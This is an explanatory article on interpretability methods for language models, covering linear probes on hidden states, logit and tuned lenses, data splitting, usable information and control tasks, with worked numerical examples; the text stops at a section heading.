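# What language models represent and what they output: reading hidden states with separate predictors

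## What is the difference between what a model represents and what it outputs?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Between input and output it produces many intermediate numbers, and researchers with access to the program can record all of them. Here, a model represents the information that someone could work out from those numbers, and its output is the text that a user sees. The two often agree, but they can differ. For example, a model may answer "yes" to every question of some kind, while a simple statistical predictor that uses the model's intermediate numbers correctly sorts the same questions into yes and no.

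Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) report such a case in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They asked a small model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of the conclusions followed. The other half were wrong conclusions that each differed from the right one by a single change of meaning. The model answered YES every time, so exactly half of its answers were right. Yet a predictor they trained on the model's internal numbers scored a valid conclusion higher than an invalid one in about 96% of comparisons. The meaning of this result depends on where in the model those numbers came from and on what the model does with them.

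### From prompt to answer

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains step by step how they work. The program first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in a table. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other positions in the text, and then a feed-forward step processes the vector at each position separately. Both steps add their results to the existing vector. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. For a 100-token prompt, a model with 32 layers therefore computes 3,200 hidden states, each of which may contain thousands of numbers.

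Attention lets a position draw on earlier positions but not on later ones. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, applies this to a prompt that presents a text and then asks a question about it. The answer comes from the last position, after the last layer, so whatever the model has computed about the text can affect the answer only if it reaches that position.

There the last hidden state meets the model's own readout, also known as the unembedding matrix. This matrix has one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The model rescales the hidden state, multiplies it with a row entry by entry, and adds up the products. The sum is that token's score, its logit. In the notation of He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, a token v with row w_v receives from the hidden state h the logit

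ℓ_v = h · w_v

A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total over the whole vocabulary:

P(v) = e^(ℓ_v) / Σ_u e^(ℓ_u)

The program then picks a token. It can either take the most probable one every time (greedy decoding) or draw at random according to the probabilities (sampling). It appends the token to the text and runs the model again. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the step from the last hidden state to the logits as a linear readout. Apart from the rescaling, this step can only multiply numbers by weights and add the results.

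For a yes/no question, two rows of the matrix matter most. The margin is the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other:

m = h · (w_YES − w_NO)

If the output is restricted to these two tokens, then P(YES) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), and the greedy answer is YES whenever the margin m is above zero. Villuri and colleagues call this forced choice and score it separately from free text, in which a model can also write something other than YES or NO.

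### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers. A true statement produces the state (1, 3) and a false one produces (−1, 3). The YES row of the readout is (0.5, 1) and the NO row is (0, 0). For the true statement, the YES logit is 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 3.5. For the false one, it is 0.5 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 2.5. The NO logit is zero both times, so the margins are also 3.5 and 2.5.

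| Statement | Hidden state | Margin | P(YES) | Greedy answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | (1, 3) | 3.5 | 0.97 | YES |
| False | (−1, 3) | 2.5 | 0.92 | YES |

The model answers YES to both statements, although the first coordinate alone separates them, being positive for the true statement and negative for the false one. The second coordinate is the same for both, so it has nothing to do with truth, but it adds 3 to the margin each time. The first coordinate adds or subtracts only half a point, which is too little to change the answer.

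A probe does systematically what a reader can do by eye with this table. It is a small predictor, usually linear, that researchers fit to a model's hidden states without changing the model's own parameters. They collect hidden states for statements they know to be true or false, find the weights that best predict those labels, and test the probe on statements they held out. In this table, a probe with weights (1, 0) and a threshold of zero classifies both statements correctly.

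Information is available if a probe of a stated kind can predict it from a hidden state on held-out data, and expressed if someone can predict it from the model's own answer. He and colleagues use nearly the same terms, calling information "natively expressed" once the model's own readout favors the correct answer. In the example, truth is available but the greedy answer does not express it.

However, the margins do differ in the right direction. Someone who could see them would classify both statements correctly, without any probe, by moving the cut from 0 to 3. The error comes from where the margins sit as a group, which is the threshold offset. With other numbers in the readout rows, the example would fail in other ways.

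With hundreds of statements, the scores of true and false ones overlap. The usual measure of how well scores separate the two groups is the AUC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is a perfect ranking, and anything below 0.5 means the ranking tends to be reversed. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, moving the cut doesn't change it. In the two-dimensional example, the margins have an AUC of 1 and the answers, which are all alike, have an AUC of 0.5. In the model of Villuri and colleagues, the AUC was 0.5 for the answers, 0.887 for the margins and 0.964 for the probe, so the probe's advantage was large over the model's answers but modest over its margins.

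Psychologists have an equivalent measure, d' or sensitivity, from signal detection theory, which separates how well a judge distinguishes two classes from how readily the judge gives one answer. It is the distance between the two classes of scores in standard deviations. Laubrock computes it from the AUC as

d' = √2 · z(AUC)

where z(p) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share p of the curve below it. An AUC of 0.5 gives a d' of 0, an AUC of 0.76 gives about 1, and 0.92 gives about 2. A reversed ranking with an AUC of 0.24 gives about −1. The sign is useful, because no shift of the cut can turn a reversed ranking into a correct one.

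### Why the two can differ at all

A model can fail to use a number that a probe can read from its final state, mainly because the model's readout and the probe are trained differently.

The readout learns to predict the next token in any kind of text. As He and colleagues describe it, each training step pulls the row of the token that actually came next towards the current hidden state and pushes the rows of all other tokens away from it. Every passage in which "yes" came next has therefore shaped the YES row, including interviews, questionnaires and plays, and in most of these passages the truth of a stated fact was irrelevant. The same fixed row has to work for all of them. The second coordinate in the example might stand for something like "people usually agree at this point", which helps predict a yes in ordinary text but doesn't help answer the question at hand. A probe is trained on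 only that question, so it can give the coordinate a weight of zero and set its threshold to fit the labels.

He and colleagues give a real example where the state stays the same and only the readout changes. They took Pythia-1B, a model whose developers published copies from many stages of its training, and gave an early copy the words "The keys to the cabinet". The last hidden state favoured the incorrect "is" when decoded with the early copy's own readout, but "are" when decoded with the finished model's readout. The state already contained the information that the subject was plural, in a form that a better readout could pick up.

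Researchers can also fit probes at any layer and position and keep the best one, as long as they choose it without using the test data. The readout uses only the final layer's state at the last position. A distinction that is clear in the middle layers may be less clear by the final layer.

The output can also carry less information than the hidden state. A hidden state holds many numbers, the margin is a single number, and a yes or no is one bit. Under forced choice, each depends only on the one before it, so information about the label can be lost at each step but not added. Villuri and colleagues state this as a formal proposition. The difference w_YES − w_NO is one of the directions that a linear probe on the final state could choose, so the best possible linear probe on that state cannot rank worse than the model's own margin. A probe fitted to too few examples can rank worse, and so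 can a probe on a state from before the model has written out any reasoning, since each new token brings new hidden states. But with enough data, we should expect a probe to do somewhat better than a one-word answer, so only the size of the gap is informative.

Much of the information in a model's hidden states should be left out of its answer. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, showed pictures to models that process both images and text and asked for a one-word answer on whether a certain object, such as a blue sphere, was present. From the hidden states, their probes could predict the sphere's material and size, and the colours of other objects, with nearly perfect accuracy. The models had not been asked for these details and could not have conveyed them with a yes or no. A gap between the hidden states and the answer is puzzling only when the probe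 predicts the same thing the model was asked about.

### Three meanings of "the model knows"

Villuri and colleagues define a model as knowing a label to the degree that a linear probe can predict it from the hidden state. This definition is clear and makes knowledge easy to measure, but it is weaker than what most readers will take "knows" to mean. The sentence "The model knows that the statement is false" can mean at least three things.

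Saying that a model represents something can mean that a separate predictor can recover the information from a hidden state. This would be true even if the rest of the model did not use that part of the state.

Saying that a model represents something can mean that the model uses the information, so that changing that part of the hidden state would change the output. Fedzechkina and colleagues repeat an old warning in the field that probing measures whether information is available, not whether the model causally uses it. To establish use, researchers have to intervene, for instance by steering, which means changing a hidden state along a chosen direction during a run and observing the output.

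Or it can mean that the model can state the information, so that its answer to some reasonable prompt varies with the truth.

In the two-dimensional example, truth is available from the first coordinate. The model uses it slightly, since changing that coordinate from 1 to −1 lowers P(YES) from 0.97 to 0.92. Under greedy decoding, the model does not state it, because it answers YES whether the statement is true or false. Under sampling, the model would answer NO about 3 times in 100 to the true statement and 8 times in 100 to the false one, so a user who asked often enough could tell the two apart from the text alone.

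Anyone who claims that a model cannot state something needs to specify the prompt and the method of choosing tokens, just as anyone who claims that information is available needs to specify the kind of probe. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions an example from tests of false-belief understanding, the ability to work out that another person believes something untrue. A base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions, may be unable to answer in the format the test requires but may still show the ability in the probabilities it assigns to alternative completions.

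### Older forms of the distinction

Linguists have used a similar distinction since Noam Chomsky separated competence from performance in 1965. *Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts a recent wording that defines performance as outward behaviour and competence as the internal rules and states that explain a capacity. The standard example is a sentence such as "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died", which follows the rules of English but which most speakers struggle to understand. The usual explanation is limited working memory rather than a fault in their grammar. *Relational Schemata in BERT Are Inducible, Not Emergent* (2025) applies the distinction to an early language model, testing performance with tasks and competence by analysing internal vectors.

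*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) objects to applying the distinction between competence and performance to language models. It argues that there is no reason to think more time or working memory would change how current models handle such nested sentences, so models have no equivalent of human memory limits. This is a fair objection to the explanation, but it doesn't change the measured gap between probe and answer. Another problem seems more serious. Competence is supposed to explain behaviour, but a successful probe shows only that information is available in the model's hidden states. Treating the probe's accuracy as a measure of competence assumes that the model uses that information, which is the step that most needs evidence.

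The parallel in neuroscience is closer, because there too the researcher reads signals from inside the system. Park, Arazi and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex*, had 30 people watch a series of twelve dots and estimate the location of their common source. Halfway through, the participants had to commit themselves to "left" or "right". Later dots that contradicted this choice had less influence on the final estimate, although recordings of brain activity showed that the parietal cortex still encoded their positions precisely. The authors draw a practical conclusion that carries over to language models: a failure of encoding loses the information for good, whereas information that is encoded and merely goes unused can still be recovered. (In this literature "readout" covers everything between the encoded signal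 and the behaviour, and Laubrock uses the word in that wide sense too. A language model's own readout is the unembedding matrix alone.)

The gap between what the brain represents and what behaviour shows can be very large in animals. According to *Neuron populations across layer 2-6 in the mouse visual cortex*, Stringer and colleagues recorded up to 50,000 neurons in mice and found that the neural signals could distinguish stimuli almost 100 times more finely than the animals' behaviour did. To isolate the part of a signal that matters for behaviour, neuroscientists compute how much of the neural information is about both the stimulus and the animal's choice. *MINT*, a software toolbox for neural recordings, calls this intersection information.

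de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, think that much of their field has skipped this step. When a researcher decodes a stimulus from a brain scan, the researcher is the receiver of the signal, and the result leaves open whether any other part of the brain can receive it. They compare the situation to a thermostat, in which the current in the wire counts as information only because the heater responds to it. A probe on a language model is an outside receiver in just this sense. The brain researcher can seldom go further than correlation, but in a language model, as Laubrock notes, an experimenter can record, replace and restore every internal state.

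## How is a separate predictor on hidden states built?

Once a researcher has recorded the hidden states and their labels, fitting a probe takes a few lines of code. It is harder to decide which hidden states to use and to keep the test examples truly separate from the training examples.

### Origins

The method comes from image recognition. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, studied networks that sort pictures into classes. Such a network classifies a picture from its last layer only. They fitted an additional linear classifier to each of the earlier layers as well, and called these classifiers probes. For the features h_k of layer k, a probe computes

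softmax(W h_k + b)

where W holds one row of weights per class and b one offset per class. Fitting changes W and b and leaves the network alone, so the authors compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine.

In ResNet-50, a network for classifying photographs, the probe's error on held-out pictures was 99% at the input and 31% after the last block of layers. It fell at every block but one. A layer computes its output from the previous layer alone, so it cannot add information about the picture. Alain and Bengio explain the drop in error by saying that the layers rearrange the information until a linear classifier can use it. They compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of hexadecimal digits encoding the same lion. The digits contain more information, but a person could not quickly recognize the lion from them. A probe's score therefore depends on the form of the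 information as well as its presence.

They also probed a small handwritten-digit network before training it. Its random layers still reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%, so a probe can score well even on an untrained model.

In *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) systematically probed networks that compress a sentence into one vector. They tested for ten properties, from the sentence's length to whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. For each property, they trained a small neural network, the probe, on the vectors of 100,000 sentences and tested it on 10,000 others. With vectors from one English-to-French translation network, the probe identified the tense of the main verb in 89.5% of test sentences. It also sorted sentences into eight classes by the depth of their grammatical tree and was right for 51.7% of them, compared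 with 17.9% for always guessing the most common class.

A network that had learned to reproduce its input sentence should keep the sentence's words in its vector. But in their results, the probe could tell from this vector which of 1,000 words a sentence contained only 17.5% of the time, compared with 91.6% from a plain average of word vectors. They suspect that the network stores the words in a complex form that their probe could not easily read. A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that information is missing.

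Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for a whole structure instead of a single label. Linguists draw the grammar of a sentence as a tree whose edges link words that belong together. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", the word "store" stands right beside "was", but the chef is the one without food. One edge joins "chef" to "was", and "store" is four edges away. Hewitt and Manning fitted a matrix B so that the squared distance between two words' hidden states, after multiplication by B, approximates this number of edges:

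d(i, j)² = (B(h_i − h_j))ᵀ (B(h_i − h_j))

They then linked all the words of a sentence by the set of edges with the smallest total length and counted how many edges matched the linguists' tree. In layer 15 of BERT-large, an early transformer, 82.5% of the edges matched. Linking each word to the next one gave 48.9%, and the best baseline, which passed simple word vectors through a network with random weights, gave 59.8%. The model's vectors had 1,024 dimensions, but accuracy stopped improving once B's output had 64 to 128.

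*A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) replaced the distance formula with a conventional parser of the same size. The parser recovered more edges in seven of nine languages, by 11.1 percentage points in English, but did worse on a second, less common measure. Two predictors of equal size can give different estimates of how much grammar the same vectors contain. According to Hewitt's own explanation of the method, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a probe tests whether a model encodes a property in a form that the probe can extract, which does not settle whether the model has learned the property.

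The distance probe is still in use. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) studies it alongside an extension that also predicts the direction and grammatical type of each edge, and *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) fits a 64-dimensional distance probe to each layer. But most work on the gap between representation and output uses Alain and Bengio's simpler classifier from 2016. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, write it in the same form, Wh + b.

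### Recording and fitting

Suppose a researcher wants to predict whether statements are true from the hidden states of a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per state. She has 400 claims, some true and some false, and words each one five ways, for a total of 2,000 statements. She runs the model once on each statement, keeping its parameters frozen, and saves the hidden states at the chosen token position. Each run produces the states of all layers, so to compare the layers she only has to fit 32 small predictors.

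The labels come from outside the model, for instance from a database or from human annotators, although some methods search for a direction without labels. For a yes/no label y_i, which is 1 or 0, the usual probe is a logistic regression. It turns the hidden state h_i into a probability

p_i = 1/(1 + e^(−(w · h_i + b)))

and the fitting procedure searches for the weights w and offset b that minimise

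−(1/n) Σ_i [y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i)] + λ‖w‖²

The first part is small when the probe gives high probability to the correct labels. The second part, the penalty, is the sum of the squared weights times a constant λ. It discourages large weights that happen to fit the training statements. The total of the two parts has only one minimum, so two researchers with the same data and λ should obtain the same probe.

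If the label is a number, such as a date or a probability, the counterpart is ridge regression, which minimises

(1/n) Σ_i (y_i − w · h_i − b)² + λ‖w‖²

Once the averages are subtracted from the states and labels, the solution is w = (HᵀH + nλI)⁻¹ Hᵀy, where H has one row per statement and I is the identity matrix. With fewer statements than dimensions, HᵀH has no inverse, and infinitely many sets of weights fit the data equally well without the penalty. Adding the penalty makes the solution unique.

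### Keeping related examples together

The simplest test is to fit the probe on a random 80% of the statements and score it on the other 20%. If the dataset includes several wordings of each fact, the probe can score very well on this test even when the hidden states contain no information about truth.

Take six facts with two wordings each, where A, B and C are true and D, E and F are false. Let each hidden state have six coordinates, with a 1 in the place of the fact that the statement is about and 0 elsewhere. The state then identifies the topic and nothing more. Ridge regression with labels 1 and −1 and λ = 1/6 gives these results:

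| Training statements | Weights for A to F | Score of true test statements | Score of false test statements | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording of every fact | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Both wordings of A, B, D and E | 0.6, 0.6, 0, −0.6, −0.6, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the first row, the probe has memorised each topic's label, and the same topics appear again in the test. In the second row, topics C and F did not appear in training, so their weights are zero and the probe's predictions are no better than chance.

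If a large set of such pairs were split at random, with 80% of the statements used for training, about 80% of the test statements would have the other member of their pair in the training data. The memorising probe would get all of these right and half of the others, for an accuracy of about 90%. With five wordings per fact, over 99% of the test statements would have at least one other wording in the training data.

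The leak can also lower a probe's score. If every true statement is paired with a false one on the same topic, as in the logic test by Villuri and colleagues, a probe that has memorized topics gives the false statement the label of its true partner. A random split can then hide a real signal.

To prevent overlap between training and test data, researchers can split the data by group, putting all wordings of a fact, or a statement and its foil, in the same set. Conneau and colleagues did something similar for tense, ensuring that no verb form that determined a label in training did so in the test. Even so, a probe on the average of word vectors reached 89.1% accuracy, because in 95.2% of the test sentences the main verb had the same tense as most other verbs around it. Grouping removes the overlaps that the researcher knows about, but other shortcuts can remain.

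Error bars also need to account for rewordings, since five wordings of one fact are not five independent observations. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) estimates its error bars by repeatedly drawing whole test cases at random, each with all its rewordings.

### Choosing the layer without using the test data

Training a predictor on each of 32 layers and reporting the best test score also overstates accuracy. If no layer contained information about truth, each predictor's accuracy on 100 independent test statements would vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the best of 32 independent attempts would average about 60%. Neighbouring layers have similar states, so the actual overestimate is smaller, but still present.

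The researcher should therefore choose the layer using only the training data. She divides her 400 true and false claims into five parts of 80 and sets one part aside. She splits the other 320 again, fits a predictor for every combination of layer and λ on some of them, and scores it on the rest. She then refits the predictor with the best combination on all 320 and tests it once on the 80. She repeats this with each of the other four parts as the test set and averages the five scores. If the chosen layer differs between rounds, she should report that, because a layer chosen only once may have won by luck. She should make any other choice that depends on the labels, including the token position, in the same way.

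### Which token position and how many layers

The last token of the prompt is the natural place to start probing. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden state at the last token can draw on the whole question. The model's own readout also uses the hidden state at that position. For these reasons, comparing the probe's prediction with the model's answer is cleanest there.

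The hidden state at a sentence's last token can also contain a good deal of information about the words before it. Zhang and McCoy gave three recent language models sentences such as "the actor will see the chef." and probed the last-layer state at the full stop. Linear probes identified the subject, verb and object from that one vector with high accuracy, although the subject and object could each be any of 77 occupations.

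A hidden state read at the answer token, once the model has written its answer, also reflects the answer itself. This is useful for predicting whether the model has just made a mistake. But the probe then has an input that wasn't available when the model chose its answer, so a probe that is more accurate than the answer no longer shows what information the model had before answering.

Researchers can also pool the states of several positions into one vector by averaging them or taking the largest value of each coordinate. Conneau and colleagues compared using the last state with pooling by largest value in an older kind of network, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their probe identified which target word a sentence contained 47.3% of the time from the last state and 87.3% from the pooled vector. Pooling helps when the relevant word could be anywhere in the sentence,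 but it can dilute information that only one position encodes. When the model split a word into several tokens, Hewitt and Manning averaged the states of those tokens.

Starting with a single layer is usually best. Joining all 32 states in the example into one vector would give the probe 131,072 inputs for the same 2,000 labels, and much of the input would be redundant because each layer only adds an update to the vector it receives. If different layers contribute different information, one can fit a probe to each and average their scores. The averaging adds hardly any weights beyond those of the probes.

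### Linear or nonlinear

A linear probe can find information only if it lies along some direction in the space of hidden states. Suppose two coordinates of a hidden state are each 1 or −1, and the label is "yes" when they agree. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are labeled "yes" and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are labeled "no". No straight line can separate the two groups, but a small neural network can.

However, a more powerful probe may compute something that the model has not. The text of an arithmetic problem determines the answer, so a large enough network could learn to solve the problem from hidden states that encode only its digits. Researchers check for this using control tasks with arbitrary labels. Hewitt and Manning concede that a deep network would almost certainly parse better than their probe. They chose a strict form to test a precise claim about how the vectors encode grammar.

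A linear probe is also well suited to comparing hidden states with answers because the model's own readout is linear, apart from the rescaling. At the final layer, both predictors can therefore do the same kind of arithmetic and differ mainly in their weights. If the linear probe fails, a nonlinear one is a sensible second test.

### How many labels are enough

With 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier with an offset can perfectly fit any labels, even random ones, for up to 4,097 statements, barring special cases such as duplicates. A perfect score on 2,000 training statements is therefore not evidence that the classifier has found a real pattern. Alain and Bengio faced a more extreme version of this problem because some layers of their image networks had millions of features. They suggest reducing the number by pooling the features or using a fixed random subset of them.

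The number of labels needed for a good test score depends on how far apart the classes are, relative to the noise. A simplified case shows the relationship. Let both classes have the same noise in each of D dimensions, and let the ideal probe have sensitivity δ, measured as d'. If the researcher uses the difference between the two class averages as her probe, n labels in equal halves give a sensitivity of about

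d' = δ² / √(δ² + 4D/n)

The term 4D/n comes from errors in estimating the averages, which add up over all dimensions. For an ideal probe with δ = 3, or an AUC of 0.98, the formula gives:

| Dimensions D | Labels n | d' | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 200 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| 4,096 | 2,000 | 2.17 | 0.94 |
| 4,096 | 20,000 | 2.87 | 0.98 |
| 64 | 200 | 2.81 | 0.98 |

A probe trained on 200 labels can therefore get a mediocre score even when the information is almost perfectly available. The last row assumes the vectors have been reduced to 64 dimensions without losing the relevant direction. These numbers are only a guide, because the noise in real hidden states varies by direction. One can check whether a probe has enough labels by fitting it on a quarter, half and all of the training groups. If the test score is still rising at the end, more labels would probably raise it further.

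### Reading intermediate layers through the model's own readout

There is another way to examine an intermediate hidden state, which is to treat it as if it were the final one. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, trace this idea, the logit lens, to a blogger called nostalgebraist, who published it in 2020. It rescales the state h_ℓ from layer ℓ and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U:

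LogitLens(h_ℓ) = LayerNorm[h_ℓ] W_U

The final state equals h_ℓ plus the updates from all later layers, so using the logit lens is equivalent to setting those updates to zero. The lens needs no labels or fitting, and it gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. In GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that its predictions approach the model's final prediction fairly steadily from layer to layer.

The method works less well on several other models. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token. Even where its predictions look sensible, the lens can be systematically biased toward certain tokens. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average token probabilities differed from those of the final layer by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the same measure gave 0.0068 bits between the outputs of a small and a large Pythia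 model.

One reason is that layers can encode the same thing along different directions. In the two-dimensional example, the final states were (1, 3) for a true statement and (−1, 3) for a false one, and the YES row of the readout was (0.5, 1). Suppose an earlier layer held the same numbers in reverse order, (3, 1) and (3, −1). If we ignore the rescaling, the logit lens would compute margins of 2.5 and 0.5, while the model's final margins are 3.5 and 2.5. Swapping the coordinates before applying the readout would give the final margins.

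The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues learns such a correction for each layer, consisting of a matrix A_ℓ and an offset b_ℓ:

TunedLens(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" fits A_ℓ and b_ℓ on ordinary text so that the lens's probabilities come as close as possible to the model's final probabilities. The unembedding matrix stays fixed. The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every depth the paper compared, and it had much less bias.

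A probe is trained to predict the correct label, whether or not the model's answer agrees with it, while a tuned lens is trained to predict the model's output, including its mistakes. Belrose and colleagues count this as an advantage of the tuned lens, because its training does not reward learning anything beyond what the model has learned. But it is a limitation when the goal is to find information that the answer omits. If a direction in the hidden state separates true from false statements but has no effect on the output, using it does not improve the tuned lens's predictions. The logit lens at the final layer is the model's own readout, so it cannot reveal a difference there between what the hidden state represents and what the model outputs. Lenses are more useful for following how the model's prediction develops across layers.

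The text used to fit a lens also affects what it outputs. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He and colleagues fitted one Jacobian lens on English text and another on Chinese text for the model Ministral-3-8B. The Jacobian lens is a newer type that also estimates its correction from text. At one layer, the two lenses disagreed on the top token for every prompt, although they read identical hidden states. Lenses refitted on other text in the same language disagreed on at most 10% of prompts at that layer. An English word produced by a lens from a middle layer is therefore not enough to show that the model is computing in English.

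## How much of a probe's success belongs to the model?

Researchers train a probe on correct labels, often thousands of them. If the probe then does well on new examples, the model may have computed the answer and encoded it in its hidden states. Or the probe may have learned the task from the labels, using hidden states that encode little more than the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how to distinguish these two explanations, and researchers still disagree.

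### The text already contains the information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the way the question is usually put. Researchers say that a hidden state "contains information" about a label. The standard measure of this is the mutual information between the label T and the hidden state R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

The entropy H(T) is the average number of bits needed to specify the label T, and H(T | R) is the average number still needed once the hidden state R is known. A yes/no label that is "yes" half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. If the hidden state determines that label, H(T | R) is zero, and the label and hidden state share 1 bit of information.

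No computation on a text can increase the information it shares with a label, a result called the data-processing inequality. A model computes its hidden states from the text alone, so they cannot share more information with the label than the text does. Pimentel and colleagues add that they do not share less either. Hidden states are long lists of real numbers, and two different sentences will practically never produce identical ones, so in principle someone could recover the sentence from them. The sentence and its hidden states therefore contain exactly the same information about any label. This argument doesn't depend on what the model has learned, so it also applies to a model with random weights.

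If probes measure mutual information, the common preference for simple probes makes no sense. Any probe's average loss gives a lower limit on the mutual information, and the lower the loss, the tighter the limit, so researchers should always use the best probe they can build. It also makes no sense to ask, as researchers often do, whether the hidden state encodes the property or the probe has learned the task, because on this view there is no difference. Researchers would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the model.

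Pimentel and colleagues then compared BERT's hidden states with fastText, a table that gives each word the same vector in every sentence. They trained deep networks on both to predict words' parts of speech in eleven languages. BERT gave the higher estimate of information in only five. For labeling the grammatical relation between two words, BERT did better in all eleven, but the largest gain, in English, was 0.55 bits out of 4.48, or about 12%.

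In the other six languages, the estimated information about parts of speech was slightly lower for BERT than for fastText. The true amount cannot be lower for BERT, because its hidden state also identifies the word. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the lower estimates to limited training data, which left one probe further from its ideal than the other. The estimates therefore partly measured how easy the information was to extract, which mutual information ignores. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this and end by urging researchers to define ease of extraction properly.

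### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) offers a suitable definition of information. The paper starts with the example of an intercepted, encrypted message. The message contains as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text does, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but it is useless to everyone else.

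Xu and colleagues therefore restrict the predictor to a chosen class V, such as all linear classifiers. A predictor's loss on one example is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true label. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average loss that any member of the class can reach when it sees the input X, and H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest it can reach without any input. The usable information is the difference:

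I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

V-information measures how much a given class of predictors can extract from a hidden state about a label. If the class contains every possible predictor, V-information equals the mutual information. For linear regression, it corresponds to R², the share of variance explained, multiplied by the label's variance.

Processing can increase usable information. In the previous section's example, two coordinates are each 1 or −1, all four combinations are equally common, and the label is "yes" when the coordinates agree. Without input, the best prediction is 50%, which gives a loss of 1 bit per example. A linear classifier given both coordinates cannot do better, because any weights that lower the loss on some of the four points raise it by at least as much on the others. Suppose a layer multiplies the coordinates and passes on only the product z, which is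 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". A logistic classifier with weight w on z then has a loss of log₂(1 + e^(−w)), which is 0.45 bits for w = 1 and 0.01 bits for w = 5.

| What the classifier sees | Mutual information with the label | Lowest linear loss | Linearly usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Their product | 1 bit | approaches 0 bits | approaches 1 bit |

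The layer even loses information, since the product is 1 whether both coordinates were 1 or both were −1. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that none of this violates the data-processing inequality, because the layer only makes existing information easier to use.

This answers the objection, at a price: two classes of predictors can give opposite results for the same hidden state.

However, usable information in a hidden state is not necessarily the model's contribution, because a linear classifier on simple word counts may find just as much. *Data Checklist* describes a conditional measure of usable information that excludes what baseline features, such as word counts, already provide. The measure is the lowest loss with the baseline features alone minus the lowest loss with the baseline features and the hidden state together.

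### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang tried to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They worked with the language model ELMo and probes that assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. As a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising which tag goes with which word. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

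| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 points higher on the random ones, so its extra capacity mostly helps it memorise. The linear probe also memorises a good deal.

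Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer's states, and that the probe uses a word's identity as a shortcut to its part of speech.

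Pimentel and colleagues reply that selectivity penalises probes for memorising, although memorised words are a large part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that its probes did much worse at a control task when a random model replaced the trained one. The control score therefore depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe's capacity. Hewitt and Liang's results are consistent with this, since their linear probe scored 71.2% on the random tags using one layer's hidden states and 65.2% using the other's.

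*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the check on a probe's capacity. Selectivity works best for labels attached to words, because the same words appear in both the training and test sets, but it adds little for probes that classify whole statements as true or false. Suppose a researcher gives every fact a random label, shared by all its wordings, and keeps all wordings of a fact on the same side of the split. Then no probe, however large, can be expected to score better than 50% on the test facts, so selectivity is just accuracy on the real labels minus 50 points. The random-label control is still worth running, because a score clearly above 50% would indicate that facts had leaked from the training set into the test set.

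### Description length

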